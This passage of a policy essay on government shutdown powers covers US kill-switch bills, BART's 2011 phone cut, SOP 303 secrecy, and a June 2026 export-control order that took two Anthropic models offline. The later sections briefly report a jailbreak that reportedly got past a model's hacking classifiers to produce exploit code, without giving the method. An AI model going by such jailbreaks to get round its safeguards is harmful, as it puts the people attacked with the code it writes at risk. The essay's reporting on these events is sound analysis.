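Scientific American's *Conspiracy theory* argued that the bill gave the president no power to stop all internet traffic, though many people thought it did. The article is right about the wording, because the clause covered only traffic to and from compromised systems. But a phone company's main lines could themselves be critical infrastructure, and an order to isolate them would affect everyone whose traffic they carry. Isolation could also harm the systems it was supposed to protect, since power and water companies use commercial internet providers to link their sites and order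 spare parts.

The senators rewrote the clause that summer, removing the word "shutdown". The August draft (U.S. Senate, 2009) applied when there was an "immediate threat to strategic national interests" involving a compromised government or critical network. It let the president "direct the national response to the cyber threat", in coordination with industry, if he found this necessary for national defence and security. According to eWeek, CDT considered it unclear whether the president could still shut down traffic.

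CDT had a point, because "direct the national response" doesn't specify any measures or rule any out, so a president's lawyers could have read it as allowing a shutdown. The first draft was more alarming but clearer about what it allowed.

Dark Reading's *Latest Version Of Cybersecurity Act Lessens Presidential Power* reports that a later version of the bill, produced within a year of the first, no longer let the president disconnect networks on his own authority. Instead, it would have required him to draw up and rehearse emergency plans with the companies that own critical networks. According to the bill's text, as quoted by eWeek, this was meant to clarify everyone's "roles, responsibilities and authorities". Snowe argued for cooperation because private companies owned nearly 90% of this infrastructure.

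### Lieberman, Collins and Carper's bill

Joseph Lieberman, the independent senator who chaired the homeland security committee, introduced a rival bill in June 2010 with Susan Collins, the committee's senior Republican, and Tom Carper, a Democrat. They kept an emergency power but tried to limit it with conditions. The U.S. Senate's *Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act of 2010* (2010), or S. 3480, includes both their original text and the version the committee sent to the full Senate in December.

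In the December version, the president could declare a "national cyber emergency" if someone was exploiting or about to exploit a weakness in a way that disrupted or seriously threatened the information systems on which "covered critical infrastructure" depended. He had to specify which infrastructure he meant. A system was covered only if its disruption would cause a national or regional catastrophe.

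DHS interpreted "catastrophe" to mean some combination of more than 2,500 prompt deaths, more than $25 billion in first-year economic damage, mass evacuations lasting over a month, and severe harm to national security capabilities. The committee said it expected DHS to keep using these high thresholds, but they were the department's interpretation, and a later secretary might have lowered them.

The director of a new cybersecurity centre in DHS would then have ordered the emergency measures, which had to be the "least disruptive means feasible". Companies had to comply immediately. They could propose alternative measures, but had to follow the original order until the director approved the alternative. The bill set civil penalties for companies that refused and protected those that complied in good faith from most lawsuits. A company with doubts about an order would therefore have had a strong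 incentive to obey it first.

Emergency measures lapsed after 30 days unless the director explained in writing why they were still needed and the president reaffirmed the emergency. The original text allowed 30-day renewals indefinitely, but the committee capped them. According to its report, any extension beyond 120 days needed the approval of Congress. But the bill's wording allowed one 30-day extension and then up to "3 additional" ones, which on a literal reading adds up to 150 days.

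To continue the measures after that, Congress would have had to pass a joint resolution, which could approve at most another 120 days. The bill provided a fast procedure for this, with no committee stage, no amendments and a ten-hour limit on Senate debate. The measures in S. 3480 would have ended if Congress did nothing, whereas under Section 706 Congress has to act to end a wire closure early. The S. 3480 rule is an improvement because legislatures often fail to act against a president during an emergency.

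The committee also added provisions barring the director from taking control of covered infrastructure or restricting communications that merely passed over it. But he could still restrict those communications if he determined that no other measure would keep the infrastructure, or the country's wider information network, working. Since covered infrastructure included vital parts of telecoms networks, he could have blocked ordinary people's traffic based on his own finding.

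The bill required the president to tell Congress about an emergency before the measures began, or as soon as possible afterwards with reasons for the delay. It gave the courts a much smaller role. Steve DelBianco of NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, complained in eWeek's *U.S. Senators Say Cyber-Security Bill Different From Egypt's Web 'Kill Switch'* that the bill explicitly kept judges out. He said companies could appeal to the homeland security secretary but couldn't go to court over whether their systems belonged on the critical list.

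### Whether a new law can narrow an old one

The sponsors' main defence was that their bill would restrain the president. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Myth vs. Reality* (2010), a fact sheet they issued that June, argued that section 706 already gave him "nearly unchecked authority" and that S. 3480 would make him "far less likely" to use it. The argument has some merit. A president who can order a phone company to block an attack has less reason to take over the company, and DHS had just told the committee that it would look to section 706 in a cyberattack.

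The Center for Democracy & Technology (2010), one of the bill's sceptics, wrote to the sponsors on 24 June, the day of the committee's vote, that their latest amendment improved the bill in several respects.

But the bill would also have created a new power. The committee's report describes S. 3480 as filling a gap, because section 706 might not allow more limited orders or orders to companies outside the communications sector. The bill's trigger was also easier to meet than section 706's trigger for wire networks, since it required only an imminent attack by "any individual or entity" rather than a threat of war.

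The bill's emergency section also did not limit section 706. A president who wanted to avoid the new conditions could have proclaimed a threat of war and used the old law instead. Judges are reluctant to conclude that Congress repealed a law without saying so, though they sometimes let a detailed new statute prevail over a general old one. The claim that S. 3480 narrowed the president's authority was therefore a prediction about how presidents would behave. To narrow that authority in law, Congress would have had to write a limit on section 706 into the bill.

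### Egypt and the 2011 bill

The sponsors were already disputing the "kill switch" label in June 2010, seven months before Egypt cut off its internet. The Egyptian shutdown made the label harder to get rid of, because Americans had now seen a president cut off a country's internet. Bloomberg (2011) reported that some businesses and consumer groups grew more concerned about the bill after President Mubarak's shutdown.

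On 17 February 2011, less than a week after Mubarak resigned, the three senators introduced a revised bill, S. 413, renamed the Cybersecurity and Internet Freedom Act. In a speech in the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2011), Collins called section 706 "a crude sledgehammer built for another time and technology" and Mubarak's actions "totally inappropriate".

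Bloomberg found the bill almost identical to its predecessor apart from two changes. One stated that neither the president nor any other federal official would have the authority to shut down the internet, "notwithstanding" the bill itself or section 706. S. 3480 had lacked this explicit limit on the section 706 power.

It is unclear how much the ban would have prevented, because the clause didn't say what counted as shutting down "the Internet". Closing one company's network or cutting mobile data in one city might not have qualified, yet most shutdowns in India and Myanmar are local. Collins herself noted that experts doubted whether anyone could technically shut down the whole internet in the United States, so the ban may have done more to reassure people than to restrain the government.

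The other change was more useful because it let owners challenge in federal court the government's decision to put their systems on the critical list, which answered DelBianco's complaint. But Collins described court review only of that decision, which officials would normally make long before an attack. She didn't mention any special way to challenge an emergency order while it was in force, when a company or its customers would most need one.

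Civil-liberties groups had asked the sponsors for stronger protection of speech and privacy. Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Internet Kill Switch Legislation* (2011) reports that the groups still opposed any broad government authority over the internet after the revision.

### Why the bills died

The two earlier bills mostly ran out of time. The homeland security committee sent S. 3480 to the full Senate on 15 December 2010, and S. 773 followed on 17 December, according to the U.S. Senate's *Cybersecurity Act of 2009* (2010). Both lapsed when that Congress ended less than three weeks later, as all unfinished bills do. LegiScan's *Cybersecurity and Internet Freedom Act of 2011* (2011) records a hearing on S. 413 on 23 May 2011 and no further progress.

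The kill-switch controversy probably hurt all three bills, but they had other problems too. S. 3480 and S. 413 would also have made companies meet government security requirements even when there was no emergency, and the June 2010 fact sheet disputed the claim that this would burden business and limit innovation. In 2012 several of the same senators proposed a cybersecurity bill without the emergency power. Business groups objected to its security standards, and it also failed in the Senate.

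### What remained

Because the opponents won, the president kept the broader wartime power without the limits in S. 413. The sponsors could reasonably see this as perverse, but the opponents' position makes sense if an old, unused statute is less dangerous than a new one with a staff and a budget. S. 3480 would have required companies to keep response plans ready for the director to activate, so it would have built up the capability for a shutdown as well as the authority. In Myanmar, a similar duty to prepare was already law when the generals seized power.

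A cleaner solution would be to repeal section 706 without replacing it. In September 2020 Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, and Representative Tulsi Gabbard, then a Democrat, introduced versions of the Unplug the Internet Kill Switch Act, which aimed to take these emergency powers away from the president. Congress didn't pass it and hasn't repealed the section since. Repeal would be a problem if the country ever needed to silence transmitters that were guiding enemy aircraft, which was Congress's concern when it last revised the radio power in 1951. Congress could keep a power for that purpose while repealing the broader power over phone networks.

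The section was still in force on 9 April 2026, according to an unofficial copy of the U.S. Code's *War powers of President*. A 2012 executive order, which the official edition of the Code still cites, delegates most of the section's powers to the director of the White House science office, who can use them only after the president issues the necessary proclamation.

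## The BART shutdown of 2011 and the secret federal plan for wireless networks

On 11 August 2011, less than three months after the Senate's hearing on the last kill-switch bill, the commuter railway Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) cut off mobile phone service in some of its San Francisco stations to hinder a protest. BART controlled the power to the phone equipment in its stations, so it could turn the equipment off without using section 706 or any other shutdown law. The federal government already had a procedure for shutting down wireless networks, but it has kept most of the text secret.

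### Three hours underground

A BART police officer had shot and killed Charles Hill, a 45-year-old homeless man, on 3 July. Police said Hill had lunged at officers with a knife. On 11 July, protesters gathered at the station, blocked train doors, and in one case climbed on top of a train. In a letter to customers, BART (2011) said the protesters had disrupted 96 trains, about two thirds of those running at rush hour. It also said overcrowding could push people off the platforms, which are five feet above a track with an electrified rail.

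On 10 August, BART's police received information about a second protest, planned for the next day. Colour-coded teams would go to several platforms, receive instructions by phone, and text each other the positions of police officers.

BART's chief spokesman, Linton Johnson, thought of cutting phone service as he lay awake early on the 11th. He told the Associated Press (2011) that the police had asked employees for any ideas, "good or bad, constitutional or unconstitutional". The deputy police chief, Ben Fairow, liked Johnson's idea, and the interim general manager, Sherwood Wakeman, who had previously been the agency's top lawyer, approved it.

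The Bay Citizen, a local news site, obtained the emails, and flyingpenguin's blog post *BART Wireless Ban Email Exposes "Not a Whole Lot of Thought"* quotes its report. Fairow had asked his colleagues, "Can anyone think of a downside?" Wakeman approved the plan by 8:45 a.m., after officials had discussed it for 15 to 30 minutes.

It is still slightly unclear who gave the order. METRO Magazine's *BART wireless policy will limit shutdowns* (2011) gives a different version from the police chief, Kenton Rainey, who said the order was his and that he gave it because he had heard demonstrators were going to chain themselves to trains. Both accounts could be true if Rainey acted on Wakeman's approval. BART's board heard about the plan before 5 p.m., possibly after the cut had begun.

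BART turned off the power to its underground phone equipment at 4 p.m. and restored it at 7 p.m., an hour earlier than planned. Phones didn't work on the affected platforms and worked poorly in parts of the concourses above them, but service at street level was normal. BART first said it had asked the phone companies to cut service, then changed its statement a few hours later, according to Computerwoche's *Bay Area transit police cut mobile service to thwart protest* (2011). An AT&T representative told Mother Jones (2011) that no phone company had anything to do with the shutdown. BART says it notified the companies shortly beforehand.

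The closest thing BART had to a legal basis was its contracts with the phone companies. Urgent Communications' *San Francisco ire* reports a defence of BART based on a clause in those contracts that let the railway take necessary action to protect the public. The clause may settle any dispute between BART and AT&T, but passengers hadn't agreed to it, and a public agency can't use a contract to avoid its obligations under the First Amendment.

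BART argued that the shutdown was constitutional because it stopped only unlawful activity, since BART banned protests on platforms but allowed them in the parts of its stations outside the ticket gates. This is a reasonable defence of the ban on platform protests but a weaker one of the shutdown, which also stopped ordinary passengers from calling home or dialling 911, the US emergency number. BART had put more than 120 extra officers and staff in the stations and on trains, and passengers could use courtesy phones and train intercoms. Nobody reported an emergency to BART during the shutdown.

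The protest didn't happen, and the board's president, Bob Franklin, credited the shutdown. He may have been right, but the extra police could also have deterred people. The following Monday, about 50 people protested against the shutdown. BART left phone service on that day but briefly closed four stations.

In *No More Cell Phone Censorship on BART* (2011), Nicole Ozer of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) called BART the first known US government agency to block mobile service to disrupt a political protest. But the ACLU had no immediate plans to sue, and no court seems to have ruled on whether the shutdown was legal.

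### BART's policy and the federal inquiry

On 1 December 2011 BART's board unanimously adopted a policy on interrupting cell phone service, described in BART's *Extraordinary circumstances only for cell phone interruptions* (2011). The policy allows BART to cut service only on "strong evidence of imminent unlawful activity" that threatens safety, such as someone using phones to set off explosives. BART must promptly tell its board and the emergency services. According to CBS News, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, asked BART to add a requirement that the safety benefits of a cut outweigh its risks.

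The policy would have improved the discussion on the morning of 11 August by making officials consider a downside to cutting service, but it might not have changed the result. The earlier draft, BART's *Proposed Cell Service Interruption Policy*, also allowed cuts to prevent "substantial disruption of public transit services", and none of BART's announced revisions changed that provision. BART's officials could have found that the planned protest met this standard, and the policy doesn't require anyone outside the agency to agree.

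The FCC chairman, Julius Genachowski, praised the policy and promised national guidance that would set a "high bar" for shutdowns, according to Next TV's *FCC to Provide Guidance on Cell Phone Service Interruptions*. In March 2012 the agency opened an inquiry with *Commission Seeks Comment on Certain Wireless Service Interruptions* (2012). It asked who should be able to request a shutdown, who should review the decision, and whether phone companies could block other calls while letting 911 calls through. But it declined to take comments on the details of the existing federal procedure.

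Public Knowledge and seven other groups told the FCC that wireless shutdowns threaten public safety, whether a government orders them or a company chooses them. Downes and Szoka agreed in *Courts, Not FCC, Should Protect Free Speech* that BART had clearly violated the First Amendment, but they thought a court should say so because the FCC had no authority over the matter. The FCC doesn't appear to have issued the guidance Genachowski promised.

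### California's court-order law

California went further than BART or the FCC. A 2013 law required state and local agencies to get a judge's order before cutting phone service. Before that law was due to expire, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1034* (2017) replaced it with one that has no expiry date.

It applies when an agency wants to interrupt service to prevent illegal use or to protect public health, safety or welfare. The agency's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, must apply to a judge under oath. The judge can approve the cut only after finding that

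- there is probable cause to believe that someone is using the service, or will use it, for an unlawful purpose;
- serious, direct and immediate danger will result without immediate action;
- the cut is narrowly tailored to avoid infringing free speech and other rights;
- people would still have ample other ways to communicate.

The application must also describe any disruption to emergency calls and other practical disadvantages the agency has considered. The order either sets a fixed duration or requires the agency to restore service once the danger has passed.

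There are two main exceptions. Police can cut off service to a hostage-taker or an armed person behind a barricade without a judge's order. An agency can also act first in an "extreme emergency" involving immediate danger of death or great bodily injury, if it has no time to get an order and the cut would qualify for one. It must then apply to the court within six hours if possible and within 24 hours at the latest, and it must explain any delay beyond six hours under penalty of perjury. The law doesn't cover several kinds of interruption, including those that protect network security or stop prisoners using illicit phones.

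BART would have had trouble using the emergency exception on 11 August. Its police had the crucial information the day before, and Wakeman approved the cut more than seven hours before it started, so BART had time to see a judge. The judge might still have approved the shutdown, given the crowded platforms and the courtesy phones, but BART would have had to explain under oath why it needed to disconnect every passenger to stop the few dozen protesters it may have expected.

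The law offers less protection once a shutdown has begun. Anyone who loses service can ask a court to restore it, but a three-hour shutdown would be over before most people could file. The law also covers only services that connect to the ordinary phone network and have to provide 911 access, so some purely internet services may fall outside it. It binds the state and its local governments, but not federal agencies.

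Federal agencies may also make the final decision on the largest shutdowns. When an order would cut off every customer of a service in an area, the local agency has to send it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which decides whether to ask the federal government to "authorize and effect" the shutdown. An earlier version of the law named the federal procedure as the Emergency Wireless Protocol, also known as Standard Operating Procedure 303. California's law therefore sets out detailed public conditions for a shutdown but ties the largest shutdowns to a federal procedure whose conditions the public can't read.

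### Standard Operating Procedure 303

After suicide bombers attacked London's transport system on 7 July 2005, US authorities cut mobile service in several road tunnels in New York as a precaution, without warning the phone companies or the public. The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of industry executives that advises the president, recommended a single process to prevent such improvised cuts. The government approved Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303) in 2006.

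The committee published an outline of how the plan works. A state's homeland security adviser, the adviser's designee, or DHS's operations centre can request a shutdown. The shutdown can cover a single tunnel or bridge, or an entire metropolitan area. The request goes to the National Coordinating Center, a DHS office that works with telecoms companies. The centre checks that the request is genuine and asks a set list of questions to determine whether a shutdown is necessary. It then notifies the phone companies in the area, which turn off their equipment. A similar process restores service.

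midpage (2015), a legal research service, describes the shutdowns as voluntary for the companies. SOP 303 is an administrative procedure and not a statute, so it couldn't create a power to compel them anyway. In practice a company would be very unlikely to refuse when DHS was warning it about a bomb.

The federal plan's main purpose is to stop someone from setting off a bomb with a phone call. That goal is legitimate, but a shutdown wouldn't stop a bomber who triggers the device by hand, as the London bombers did, or who uses a phone's alarm as a timer.

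The public doesn't know the questions, how the centre verifies a request, or most of the instructions for carrying one out. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group in Washington, asked DHS for all of these on 10 July 2012 under the Freedom of Information Act, along with any rules on the oversight of shutdown decisions. DHS first found no records, according to midpage (2013), then located the procedure and withheld nearly all of it. EPIC sued in February 2013.

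### EPIC v. Department of Homeland Security

DHS relied on two exemptions for law-enforcement records. Exemption 7(E) protects techniques and procedures for investigations or prosecutions. Exemption 7(F) protects records whose release could reasonably be expected to endanger "the life or physical safety of any individual".

In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security* (2013), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected both of DHS's arguments. He held that preventing an explosion isn't an investigation or a prosecution, and that describing the people at risk as anyone who might be near a bomb wasn't specific enough.

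The appeal court reversed his decision on 10 February 2015. It found that SOP 303 had a law-enforcement purpose because it was meant to prevent crime and keep people safe, according to the summary in the Department of Justice's *Elec. Privacy Info. Center v. DHS* (2015). The court also read "any individual" literally, so DHS didn't have to say who would be in danger. "Much if not all" of the procedure was exempt, according to Justia's *Electronic Privacy Info. v. DHS* (2015), but the judges sent the case back to determine whether DHS could release any part separately.

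EPIC asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that such a broad reading would let agencies keep documents secret without meeting the standards for classifying them. This is a serious objection, because almost any emergency plan could help somebody cause harm, so an agency could withhold many of them.

According to Kenner (2017), DHS gave Boasberg a redacted version in July 2015, and he ruled that the department didn't have to disclose more. He was deciding what the public could read, so he did not rule on whether the procedure was lawful or sensible.

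### What the secrecy protects

According to midpage's summary, DHS argued that the procedure should stay secret because someone who had read it could impersonate an official and get past the verification checks. An impostor might then interfere with a shutdown while a bomb was in place. This is a good reason to hide contact numbers, passwords and perhaps the exact questions.

The risk of an impostor ordering a shutdown is a much weaker reason to hide the standard for a shutdown than to hide the passwords used to confirm an order. An impostor gains little from knowing that officials must consider emergency calls, or that an order lapses after a certain number of hours. California's law and India's 2024 rules both make conditions of this kind public.

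Because DHS withheld these parts too, outsiders can't tell whether SOP 303 rules out shutdowns aimed at protests, requires officials to try something narrower first, or sets a time limit. They also can't tell whether anyone reviews a decision afterwards. If officials shut down phone service across an American city, the public couldn't check whether they had followed the rules.

BART had no procedure and made a poor decision in half an hour, but the decision was easy to examine afterward. Reporters got the emails, the board held a public meeting within two weeks, and the agency had a written policy in less than four months. SOP 303 probably produces better initial decisions, since somebody has to verify the request and ask whether the shutdown is necessary. But if those questions are bad, nobody outside the government can get them changed.

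SOP 303 was already five years old, but it also didn't prevent the BART shutdown, because it works by passing requests to phone companies and BART didn't need their help.

### The United States as a "first-time offender"

Rosson and Anthonio list the United States among seven first-time offenders in 2025 because of TikTok. Congress had passed a law barring app stores and hosting companies from supporting the video app unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law on national-security grounds. On 18 January 2025, TikTok and other ByteDance apps went offline across the country for about 14 hours, until President-elect Donald Trump signalled that he would delay enforcement.

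Calling this a shutdown is defensible but not obvious. TikTok turned off its own service a few hours before the law took effect, and the outgoing Biden administration had said it would leave enforcement to Trump. Still, TikTok wouldn't have gone offline without the law, and the #KeepItOn definition doesn't require a government to cut off the service itself. Access Now was at least consistent, since it also treated Albania's TikTok ban as a shutdown.

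It is harder to say whether TikTok is mainly a means of communication. Rosson and Anthonio call it a "messaging app", but that label is hard to justify because most people use TikTok to watch videos, even though they can also send messages on it. Under Björksten's test of a platform's main use, blocking it looks closer to censorship.

"First-time" is accurate only within Access Now's dataset, which starts in 2016. BART's shutdown lasted three hours, was carried out by a known party, and left phones unusable in a specific place, so it would almost certainly have counted if the records went back to 2011. It was also a clearer case than TikTok, because a public agency itself switched off a network to stop a protest.

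## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. A letter from the Commerce Department had told it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, and Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign. TikTok had also switched off its own service in the United States in January 2025, just before a law took effect.

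Both products use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software and writing code that exploits them. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations that use it to fix weaknesses before attackers find them. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public with automated filters, called classifiers, that block requests for help with hacking.

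### From a phone call to a shutdown

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the order to Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and the company reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

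On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. The formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time the same day, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and both models were offline by 10 p.m. Herrera and Nolan report a 90-minute deadline before the letter arrived, while Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that Anthropic had under 90 minutes to comply with the letter.

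The government had been uneasy before that. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get an earlier version of Mythos. The company then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic's side says the company quickly cut the firm off when asked. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch.

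But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release. If so, officials reversed that decision within three days, and Anthropic had some reason to be surprised.

### A letter to one company

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods, software and technology with military uses, mostly through published rules. An is-informed letter instead tells a single company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. BIS has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The letters often precede a public rule.

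An is-informed letter binds only the company that receives it, so BIS doesn't have to publish it. BIS can also impose the requirement immediately, without the public consultation a general rule would normally need. This is sensible for chips because advance publicity would give the buyer time to stock up.

It made much less sense for a product that, by Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people could use. They learned of the order only because Anthropic announced it. The government didn't publish the letter, though reporters obtained copies. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's main requirement, a licence before any export to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person "wherever located". The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

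The order concerned foreigners, but it also stopped service for Americans, partly because of the "deemed export" rule. Under this rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the order covered some of Anthropic's engineers, including people who might have helped fix the jailbreak.

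Blocking foreign internet addresses therefore wouldn't have been enough, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Many people reach Claude through other companies' software, which sends requests to the model automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that those requests would have needed controls too. Lutnick's order took effect immediately, but with several weeks' notice Anthropic might have kept some verified American customers online.

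It is unclear whether officials meant to cause a worldwide shutdown. But they had asked Anthropic that same day to fix the models or withdraw them, so a complete withdrawal must have been close to what they wanted.

### Whether using a model is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal powers that Lutnick cited. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second, an export regulation, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

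The second power is a poor match for an order that also covered ordinary users, such as a student in Oslo. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but says that requiring licences worldwide on that ground is unprecedented.

A more basic problem with both powers is that using a model remotely may not count as an export. A person who uses Fable sends it text and gets text back, while the model's weights stay on the operator's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using cloud software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't adequately cover it.

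The government has some answers. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026), an export lawyer's analysis, notes that export controls have always covered intangible technology and argues that a frontier model is exactly what they exist to govern. Someone who asks a model enough questions can also use the answers to train a rival, and Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unpersuasive because giving a foreigner a finished program isn't a deemed export under the regulations, even though engineers can work back from the program to something like its source code.

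*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) offers the government a better argument, which is that some of a model's answers, such as working code for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. This could justify making Anthropic block those answers. It would justify blocking every foreign user only if Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to catch those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether the filters were reliable enough.

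### How serious the jailbreak was

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public account of the government's concern. He said a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited the risk of use by foreign military intelligence, and Gizmodo found no mention of cybersecurity in it. Lutnick thus cited a legal category of danger without giving the facts that had led officials to act.

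Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It had reviewed a report that it believed led to the order, and said the technique had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, adds that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

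If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable kept very little from attackers. The tests are the company's own, but the government hasn't published anything that contradicts them. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives asked for the restrictions to be lifted. They argued that the order had taken the best models away from people defending computer systems.

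The government's case is strongest for the first few days. Anthropic had described models of this class as too dangerous for general release without safeguards, and it admitted that no developer could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. On the Friday evening, officials couldn't know whether the technique would expose more than it already had. A short shutdown to find out is defensible, but the justification weakened as testing continued.

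Anthropic then trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026) argues that the government should have disclosed the jailbreak confidentially and given the company a fixed period to repair it, as security researchers do with ordinary software. The speed of the repair supports this argument, although an official could reply that Anthropic made the repair under pressure.

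### Access by approved list

Service came back in two stages, beginning on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the annex named more than 100 organisations, all American. As in Iran, officials had cut off everyone and then chosen who could reconnect, though other Claude models had stayed available throughout. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

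Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, returned before Fable. This makes more sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model than if the danger lay in a gap in Fable's safeguards. It also shows that they could have written a narrower order, at least for Mythos, whose users Anthropic already knew.

Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. According to a Reuters report carried by DW, Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for future models as well as for Mythos and Fable, the two models the order covered.

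The exact terms remain undisclosed, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, an analysis by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order. The analysis quotes Lutnick's warning that he might reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic were to "fail to adhere to its commitments". Anthropic has published some promises, including early government access to powerful new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for government research. Nobody outside the talks can tell whether these match what Lutnick demanded.

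### The order under the five questions

A single cabinet secretary, Lutnick, signed the order, and the president didn't have to proclaim an emergency first, as he would under section 706 of the Communications Act. Lutnick acted on a judgement about risk, and didn't have to show that any foreign agency had used the models or tell Anthropic what evidence he had. Because both models were hosted, Anthropic could comply within hours, but only by going further than the order required.

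No independent body reviewed the decision beforehand. Any licence application from Anthropic would have gone to the department that had just imposed the ban. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what evidence he had relied on, whether he had followed the Act's procedures for notifying the public and consulting other agencies, and what Anthropic had to do to regain access. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) contains twelve such questions.

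Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that the company dropped the case once access returned. No judge therefore ruled on the order, and the department can still use the legal theory behind it.

The order applied "until further notice". It ended after 18 days because the two sides reached an agreement. India's internet shutdown rules, despite their weaknesses, would have required an official to sign a new order after 15 days to keep the restrictions in place.

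### The supply-chain designation and the claim of retaliation

The letters and the shutdown itself clearly establish that the order was secret and broad, and that there was no formal hearing. Retaliation is an allegation, based mainly on Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain, and in early March Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The designations barred defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

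Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, set aside the designation made under a military procurement law. She found that it went beyond the statute and was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements on AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

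On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The act covers the risk that someone may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was a form of manipulation, whatever the motive, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains. The majority rejected the retaliation claim because it found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a security threat.

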